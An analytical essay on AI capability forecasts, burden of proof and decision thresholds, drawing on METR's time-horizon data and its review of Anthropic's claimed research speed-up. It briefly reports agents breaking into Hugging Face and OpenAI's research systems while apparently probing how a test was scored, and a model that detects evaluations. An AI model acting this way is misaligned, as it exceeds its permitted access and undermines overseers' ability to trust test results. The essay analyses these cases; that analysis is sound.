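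The published success rates allow a rough check. If we place each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint and put METR's curve through the two October figures, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon about 16 minutes. The 80% figure agrees with Naam's, although we made no adjustment. The March figures give a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. So the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew at a rate that would double it in 19 months.

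Naam also argues that the gap is growing. If METR's horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the figure Faisal reports, then between March and October the gap grew about threefold at 80% success and by less than half at 50%. Agents got much better at long tasks but only slightly more dependable on short ones. Each curve is based on two data points, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data, so their slow growth could easily be wrong.

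Researchers may also have given agents different tasks as the models improved, which could push the success rates either way. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the OpenAI update, mentions this warning from OpenAI. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Some of the successes may be overstated, because seemingly finished work can still need substantial correction by a person, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

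Google's data cover only one period, so they can show a gap but not whether it is growing.

### What the gap does to a date

A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, so real work reaches a given threshold 35 months later at seven months per doubling, or 18 months later at 3.6. A delay of that size can't turn a forecast of a few years into one of several decades. A widening gap can, because it means that real work is on a slower trend.

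The table starts each series in October 2026 and extends it to 167 hours, a month of work.

| Series | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 50% success | 40 hours | 3.6 months | May 2027 |
| OpenAI's real tasks, 50% | 2.2 hours | 5 months | May 2029 |
| Benchmark-based estimate, 80% | 9 hours | 3.6 months | January 2028 |
| OpenAI's real tasks, 80%, constant gap | 16 minutes | 3.6 months | July 2029 |
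| OpenAI's real tasks, 80%, own trend | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

The last two rows differ by 12 years only because their slopes differ. Seven months of data from one company is too little to establish a slope, so the 2041 date is not reliable enough to plan around. The 50% rows are more robust, and in them real work lags the tests by about two years. A forecaster who gives a 2027 date for month-long research projects, and not just for month-long test items, has to explain why that lag doesn't apply.

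### Replies for the benchmark trend

The best reply is that the two series may use different units. METR times people who are new to the task, whereas OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who knows its systems. If they do, a difference like the 5- to 18-fold one between METR's contractors and its maintainers would explain most of the gap at 80% and could explain all of the gap at 50%, which is about 18-fold. Naam allows for up to a tenfold difference and objects that the 33-fold gap is much larger. But that allowance leaves only a threefold gap, which is less than two doublings. The allowance should also shrink as tasks get longer, because an outsider can spend the first week of a month-long project learning the code and still finish at a reasonable pace. If so, the gap between the series would narrow with time.

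A second reply is that nobody measured how often people succeed at OpenAI's tasks. Even on METR's HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, people failed about half the time. Many research requests are vague or turn out to be impossible, and a human colleague might also fail more than a fifth of them. In that case, a short 80% horizon reflects problems with the requests as much as the AI's limits.

There is also evidence that agents can do longer pieces of real work when the result is easy to check. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared what people and agents have to spend to get the same improvement. People need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, though METR calls this estimate very uncertain. Four of six AI models achieved little or nothing. The best was cheaper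 than people up to a budget of $3,300, the price of 22 hours of human labour at METR's assumed rate. Companies can train AI on problems like the speedrun, where a clock shows whether each idea worked. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. So the benchmark trend probably carries over better to work with a quick, clear test of success than to work in general.

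Finally, defenders can look at overall progress instead of task lengths. The speed-up at Anthropic, which METR attributes mostly to AI, is evidence that AI is already doing useful research whatever its time horizon. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its newest model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian summary, the company's index of 92 tests has risen about 30% faster since April, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The companies may be at different stages, but so far the acceleration has been found at only one of them.

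### From capability to harm

Suppose real work does catch up with the tests. AI that can do a month of research or break into computer networks is not yet a catastrophe. A claim of harm needs at least three further premises, and its probability is a product:

chance of harm = P(capability) × P(access, given capability) × P(harmful aims, given both) × P(safeguards fail, given all three)

Capability trends are direct evidence about the first term. If better data raised it from 50% to 90% and the others stayed the same, the chance of harm would rise 1.8-fold. The others may also change, for example because faster progress leaves less time to build safeguards. A forecaster who believes this should argue for it as a separate premise.

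Access to AI agents is growing. The median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 worth of agents a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth in October. Delegation of whole jobs is growing more slowly. At Google DeepMind, the share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, and people still had to edit the other 88%. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that a new autonomy record won't by itself persuade companies to give AI control. But AI can cause some harm without being deployed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were not yet available to customers broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test.

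Harmful aims can belong to the user or to the AI. If the worry is criminals using AI for cyberattacks, harmful aims are nearly certain, and the argument depends on access and safeguards. If the worry is AI acting against human interests on its own, the argument depends mostly on whether the AI has harmful aims, and there is no good data series to extend. The Hugging Face break-in shows that AI can do serious damage without anyone asking it to. But METR's investigation found that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored, which is very different from seeking power. The break-in is one incident, and nobody has measured how often such incidents happen per unit of AI use over several years.

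Zvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that Google's new model hallucinates less than a third as often as an earlier one, oversteps its instructions less, and is much better at detecting when it is being tested. The last change makes the improved scores harder to trust, since a model that can detect tests may behave differently outside them.

Existing trend data on safeguards mostly track effort. Documented work on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose 77% between January and September 2026, but hours don't measure whether the safeguards work. OpenAI wrote in September that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace" with capabilities, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. It also hopes that automated researchers will speed up safety research. It gives no measured rate to support either the warning or the hope.

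OpenAI's response in July and August shows how hard it would be to build one. After discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, the company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and tightened its controls. When it restricted the Astra model further in August, computing power for Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week, but most of that computing power moved to other models, offsetting about 85% of the fall. A chart of restrictions would show a strong response, while a chart of total computing power in the same experiments would show almost no change.

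In a summary quoted by Zvi, Google says it cannot rule out that the "unmitigated" model, meaning the model without its safeguards, is approaching thresholds for helping with serious cyberattacks and biological harm. This is a claim about what the model could do, and judging whether the danger is real also requires evidence about the safeguards.

### A rival trend about past fears

An argument associated with the economist Robin Hanson extends a different trend. People have predicted that one new technology after another would make life worse, and nearly all of those predictions turned out to be exaggerated or false. The argument concludes that we should expect the same of fears of an AI catastrophe. It has one advantage over METR's chart, which is that its trend is about harm.

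The first problem is that nobody has a full list of cases. Like the lists of failed plateaus and failed extrapolations, this trend rests on the examples people remember. It also leaves out hopeful predictions that failed and dismissals of technologies that turned out to matter. Warnings that worked can also be mistaken for false alarms. In 1974 chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Scientists found severe losses over Antarctica in the 1980s, and governments agreed in 1987 to cut production of the gases. Anyone who looked only at the outcome might count that warning as an exaggerated fear, when the damage was limited because people believed it. And any count of technologies that ended civilisation must be zero, because otherwise nobody would be here to do the counting.

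The second problem is choosing which group AI belongs to. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from past results, gives (number of past cases + 1) ÷ (number of trials + 2). If AI is one of 1,000 technologies that people feared and none was catastrophic, the rule gives AI a 1 in 1,002 chance of being catastrophic. If AI is the first technology that can pursue goals and outthink people, there are no trials, and the rule gives one half, which reflects only the lack of data. The rule can't settle which group is right, because that depends on the original disagreement about how much AI resembles earlier technologies.

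People who answer that Hanson has picked the wrong trend therefore also need to say which trend is fundamental and which only follows from others. That explanation is a model, and they should defend its parts. For instance, they could argue that past fears mostly didn't come true because people could watch a technology's effects and correct them, and that this won't work with AI that hides what it is doing. That claim is at least partly testable.

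The two trends are compatible, but neither is enough to answer the whole question. Someone can accept that horizons will keep doubling and still use the history of fears that didn't come true as a starting point for judging the later premises, then adjust for specific differences such as the Hugging Face break-in.

### Name each premise and its evidence

A forecaster who argues from a trend in test scores to a danger should list every premise in between and give the evidence for each, or admit there isn't any. For real work, the forecaster should state the kind of work, the success rate it needs, who was timed, and results from outside the benchmark. For harm, the forecaster should state who gets access, whose aims are harmful, and why the safeguards would fail.

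Few well-known claims pass this check. Kwa and colleagues suggested that AI with a one-month horizon might threaten catastrophe, but they offered no evidence about its aims or the safeguards against it. Cotra's statement about AI overpowering humanity in a conflict leaves open why the conflict would happen.

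## Decide who must prove what, and how much evidence a decision needs

Some of the premises that link a capability trend to a harm have no data behind them. People on both sides respond by claiming that the other side has the burden of proof and must supply the evidence. Whoever has that burden loses by default while the evidence is missing, so deciding who has it often decides who wins the debate.

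### How surprising the claim is

In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, asked how good a forecast of transformative AI has to be before anyone should take it seriously. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, the foundation behind the Bio Anchors report. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. Many people respond that claims this wild need very strong evidence. Karnofsky had felt the same at first, and he tried to quantify that response.

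He suggested that people who call a claim too wild usually have a simple comparison in mind that makes it look very unlikely. Hardly any startups become Google, so a founder who expects to build the next Google has to explain what is different about this one. The comparison gives a prior, the probability before anyone looks at the details. Evidence then moves it:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

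The strength of evidence is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. If a medical test detects 80% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, a positive result has a strength of 8.

Karnofsky took his prior from an Open Philanthropy report that ignored almost everything about AI except how long people had tried to build it, how much effort they had put in, and that they hadn't succeeded. A few decades of failure are weak evidence against success in the next few decades, because the problem might take several decades to solve. The last column, which isn't in Karnofsky's essay, shows how strong the evidence must be to get from the prior to his forecast.

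| Arrival by | Prior | Karnofsky's forecast | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | at least 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |

So the evidence has to be about as strong as that medical test. Other comparisons require far stronger evidence. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there will be tens of millions of centuries, and only one of them can be the most important. Karnofsky gave this century at least a 15% chance of being that one. Getting to 15% from a starting probability of one in ten million takes evidence with a strength of about 1.8 million.

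Karnofsky replied that anyone who expects a future of billions of years should also think that we live near its very beginning, when decisive events are more likely. If humanity will spread through the galaxy within the next 1,000 centuries, each century has about a one in 1,000 chance of being the one when this happens, and the strength of evidence needed falls to about 180. He added that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that AI research is less than a century old. He didn't estimate how much these facts add.

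The strength of evidence needed ranges from 8 to 1.8 million depending on the comparison, and the method gives no way to tell which comparison is right. The argument that AI is just another technology people fear had the same problem.

Karnofsky's defence also covers less than people now use it for, because he was defending dates decades away. He thought it reasonable to object that the world economy has grown by only a few percent a year for 200 years, and he said this made him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. Many forecasters now name 2027. Laplace's rule, applied to the 70 years without success since AI research began in 1956, gives about a 1.4% chance of success in the next year. Someone who says 50% for 2027 therefore needs evidence that is about 70 times more likely if that date is right than if it is wrong. Forecasters do have much more evidence than Karnofsky had in 2021,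 but a lot of it, including METR's chart, would look much the same today if AI were going to replace human researchers in 2032, so it does little to favour 2027 over 2032.

Karnofsky's argument about past hype was stronger. A review for his foundation found one period of clear over-optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial programs. One such period is a reason for some caution about the latest forecasts, but it isn't the decades of false promises that sceptics often cite as a reason to discount them.

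### Whether doubters owe a model

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander places the burden of proof on people who claim AI will never reach some frightening level. He writes that they must either offer a model or treat AI as a black box. If they offer a model, they should have accounted for obvious inputs such as data centre growth and algorithmic progress, and be able to explain where earlier models went wrong. If they treat AI as a black box, they should accept Lindy's law, which gives a seven-year-old trend even odds of lasting seven more years. Saying that all exponentials flatten eventually does neither, because it gives no date for the flattening.

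This is fair to people who say that AI will never get there. Many doubters say only that the forecaster hasn't shown that it will. These doubters haven't made a forecast, so they don't need to provide a model. The default also limits what the forecaster can claim. Lindy's law, counting from 2019, gives the trend a 64% chance of lasting until 2030, so a forecaster who needs it to last that long can't claim 90% without a model of their own.

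Lindy's law also gives different answers depending on which process we apply it to. Efforts to build human-level AI have failed for 70 years, so by the same rule the failures have even odds of lasting until 2096 and only about a 5% chance of ending by 2030. Karnofsky would object that calendar years are the wrong unit, since the coming decades will contain a large share of all the research time and computing power ever spent on AI. That is a good objection, but it relies on knowledge about AI, and the rule is for people who claim to have none. Both the rise in capabilities and the run of failures could continue until 2030, because capabilities could keep rising at the same pace and still fall short of human-level AI. Alexander's rule puts a burden of proof on someone who predicts that a trend will bend, but it can't be used to work out how capable AI must be to be dangerous.

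### Whether a probability needs a method

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put the burden of proof on people who want governments to act. In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for estimates of human extinction from AI.

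A forecaster can estimate a risk by counting similar past cases, as car insurers do. But AI has never caused an extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the proposed substitutes, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also calculate the probability from a reliable model. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, know how their frequency falls as energy rises, and extend that curve to larger impacts nobody has observed. Data from nuclear tests and some physics show roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. This trend-based argument goes far beyond its data, but it is acceptable because physics supports both the curve and the threshold. Nobody can offer that much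 support for a trend-based argument about AI.

The remaining evidence is people's judgement of the risk. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Among forecasters with strong records on other questions, the median was 0.38%, and three quarters gave 1% or less.

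Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record, normally good evidence of skill, could not reveal a habit of exaggerating rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. The two differ on only about 1% of questions, and only slightly on those, so the average gap between their scores is around 0.01². Because luck affects the scores far more than that, it would take about 1 ÷ 0.01⁴, or 100 million, forecasts under a standard scoring rule to show reliably who was better.

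That figure assumes that the two answer different questions, most of which aren't about rare events. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 questions would be enough. If all the questions were about events with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A forecaster who gave 1% to events with a true chance of one in a million would look bad after 300 such questions, because their forecasts implied only a 5% chance that none of the events would happen. So people could test for this kind of exaggeration, but they couldn't test whether skill with other rare events carries over to extinction from AI, which is where the argument is strongest.

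Narayanan and Kapoor also list reasons why estimates might be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and one common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that happens. They grant that there are reasons for estimates to be too low, but set them aside because the people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. That makes sense for deciding whether to restrict AI, but estimating how large the risk is requires correcting for bias in both directions.

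The best reply came from a reader in the comments, who argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would increase it. They recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to do some good if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection does not apply to most capability forecasts. They think forecasting benchmark results or economic effects is useful because forecasters can build a track record on such questions, but they warn about narrow definitions. For example, on the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 was 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but gave it little weight because the question defined parity by graduate exams in maths, physics and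 computer science.

### Believing, acting and imposing

Karnofsky, Alexander, and Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly answering different questions, though they seem to disagree about a single burden of proof. Someone can believe a forecast is 20% likely to come true, prepare for it, and still think a government has no right to ban anything because of it.

People don't need to assign a burden of proof to decide what to believe. Someone who lacks evidence can hold a wide range of probabilities instead of picking a side. High stakes are a good reason to investigate a claim, but they don't make it more likely to be true. Karnofsky blurs this distinction when he says that, given the stakes, people shouldn't ignore claims that lack an expert consensus.

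People can suspend judgement about whether a claim is true, but not about what to do, because carrying on as before is also a choice, and it may be the worse one. How much evidence an action needs depends on its downsides and on what it would prevent.

Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing when they argue that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially if the burden falls mainly on some of them. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download. By contrast, a company that delays its own release needs to convince only itself. One reply is that governments that allow risky development also expose people to risks they never agreed to. That means governments shouldn't favor doing nothing by default, but anyone who wants to compel others should still explain why, with evidence those people can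 examine.

### One forecast and three decisions

Suppose forecasters give a 20% chance that, within three years, criminals will use AI agents to shut down a country's payment system, at a cost of $100 billion. An action is worth taking if

probability × loss prevented > cost of the action

so its break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss it would prevent. The figures in the table are invented, and it treats each action on its own.

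| Action | Cost | Loss prevented if the attack comes | Break-even probability | Net benefit at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a backup payment system | $5 billion | $60 billion | 8% | +$7 billion |
| License companies that train leading models | $20 billion | $80 billion | 25% | −$4 billion |
| Ban training such models for three years | $45 billion | $90 billion | 50% | −$27 billion |

The 20% forecast justifies the backup system but not the ban. Suppose the forecasters say the true chance could be anywhere from 10% to 40%. The backup is still worth building at 10%, and the ban still isn't justified at 40%, so neither decision needs a better forecast. Only the licensing decision depends on where in the range the true chance lies.

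If a study could reveal in advance whether the attack was coming, the government would license companies only if it was, and would gain 20% of $60 billion, or $12 billion, on average. So the study is worth up to that much if its result arrives before the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in the case of extinction, concrete evidence may come too late.

Waiting also does less harm when it leaves more options open. A country can stop building a backup halfway and lose part of $5 billion. A developer can delay publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and still publish them next year, but can't take them back after publishing. The harder a step is to reverse, the more evidence it should need, whether the step is a restriction or a release.

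With extinction, the formula seems to justify almost anything. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, and even the cautious forecasters' 0.38% comes to 30 million. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes any chance of it worth betting on, and see it as a reason to keep such numbers out of policy. But both estimates lead to the same conclusion, so the disagreement about probability hardly matters. The case for a restriction depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which an estimate of the chance of doom doesn't measure, as another commenter pointed out to them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would make things worse, no probability is high enough to justify them. Someone proposing a restriction therefore has to defend its effect as well as the forecast.

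### METR's finding about Anthropic

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 is a good test, because people accepted it and acted on it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The estimate was also relevant to a promise in Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for how much AI has accelerated progress. Naam describes that threshold as AI doubling the company's pace.

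METR's staff initially thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to get harder and depends on growth in computing power. After 11 weeks, most of those on the project thought the pace had roughly doubled. They are less likely to have talked themselves into this result because they didn't expect it. They had scores for unreleased models, records of training and computing power, and about 15 staff interviews. They wrote a report of about 100 pages, but the public version is much less detailed.

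#### The index and its units

The figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, so it depends on the index's units and its bias towards tasks that are easy to check. METR also sees a possible error in the other direction, because the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Anthropic's staff gave a much higher number in informal polls, where they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, Infobae reports, because people answered with little effort and because individual gains don't add up to a company's gain. The two numbers can still be consistent, since someone who becomes 12 times as fast at half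 of their work, and no faster at the rest, finishes all of it 1.8 times as fast.

#### The comparison period

An estimated speed-up is only as reliable as the estimate of the earlier pace. METR warns that Anthropic's progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 25% faster than that, a speed-up of 1.9 times shrinks to 1.5. Naam thinks that much of the acceleration in public data came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. If so, part of the acceleration would be temporary, because a company that has caught up can no longer gain from ideas its rivals have already shown to work.

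The estimate also depends on which models are included, since new unreleased ones raised it from 1.7 to 1.9. When Epoch AI tested for acceleration, one of the ways it prepared the data kept more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Anyone who quotes the 1.9 figure should want the same test run on Anthropic's index.

#### The redacted evidence

METR could say only that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings relied on it. METR admits that the public must trust its judgement far more than would be ideal.

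Someone deciding what to believe has to judge how far to trust METR as a source. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR lives on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models. METR also disclosed its internal disagreements. These are decent reasons to believe its general finding, but poor reasons to rely on a precise number. The lack of open evidence is a much worse problem when imposing rules on others, because a company that objects to a rule can't examine the evidence for it.

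McCandlish defends the redactions, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster and so increase the risk METR is worried about. Naam calls them irresponsible for a company that expects to cross such a threshold, and points out that OpenAI has published detailed records of how its agents perform. Zvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without competitors getting it.

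#### Greater inputs

The economists Imas and Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in inputs but leave open how much of the gain came from AI, according to Naam. METR is confident that one input, the computing power used for training, didn't cause the acceleration, and says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. Companies pay for the AI agents their researchers use, so the same money can count as an input in an economist's accounts and as AI assistance in METR's. Staff, data and computing power for experiments are also inputs, and METR's statement about training doesn't cover them. How much of the speed-up came from spending and how much from AI matters more for forecasting than for explaining the past. A speed-up driven by spending that grows faster every year will fade when spending growth does, while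 one driven by AI getting better at research could sustain itself. METR's best guess of 80% for AI's share favours the second explanation, but too much evidence is missing to tell how much better it fits.

These checks support a weaker version of the finding. Anthropic has very probably sped up on well-specified tasks, though possibly by as little as 1.3 times, and AI probably explains most of the change. That is enough to shorten a forecast somewhat, but it doesn't establish that progress will double again.

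### A threshold that sat just below two

Anthropic's assessment of AI's effect on its research, made before METR's study, shows how a threshold can fail. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey was too small and too vaguely worded to provide much evidence about risk, and the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed research up a lot before fully automating it.

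According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. The private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a speedup above 2x plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

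Both public statements could be true because Anthropic compared a best estimate with a threshold. When an estimate is just below a threshold, the chance that the true value is above it may be close to one half. For example, METR's November estimate was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. An early warning should go off well before the chance is that high.

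Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. Its policy counts a speed-up that the company either observes or expects, and Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because if AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. Cotra read the same report and policy and thought that the company had already met the threshold.

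A warning should be based on expected progress, because its purpose is to get precautions started before the danger arrives, and starting them a few months early does little harm compared with starting late. The same forecast would be much weaker support for an expensive requirement that binds other companies. Even as a trigger for precautions, a company's expectations have the drawback that outsiders can't easily check them. Anthropic could have announced the crossing in August on the same grounds, but the rule as described would not have forced it to.

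### Fix the standard before the evidence arrives

An action should require more evidence the more it costs and the harder it is to undo. For a cheap, reversible step, such as funding a study or building a backup, a plausible forecast with an honest range is enough. An expensive or irreversible step should be worth taking even at the lowest probability that careful forecasters give. If the step binds people who reject the forecast, they or someone who represents them should be able to see the evidence.

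Everyone should also write down in advance what would meet the standard, because it is easy to raise or lower it after seeing the result. A usable standard includes the measure, the level, how sure the judge must be, who the judge is, and what happens next. Anthropic could have written its threshold as a commitment to tell the public and tighten its safeguards when an outside evaluator with access to internal data puts the chance that progress has doubled above 25%. Given METR's November figures, statistical noise alone would have been enough to meet that threshold.

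Doubters can do the same. In OpenAI's records, agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour requests in October 2026. Anyone who agrees with Naam that AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks could say what success rate on these requests, by what month, would change their mind.
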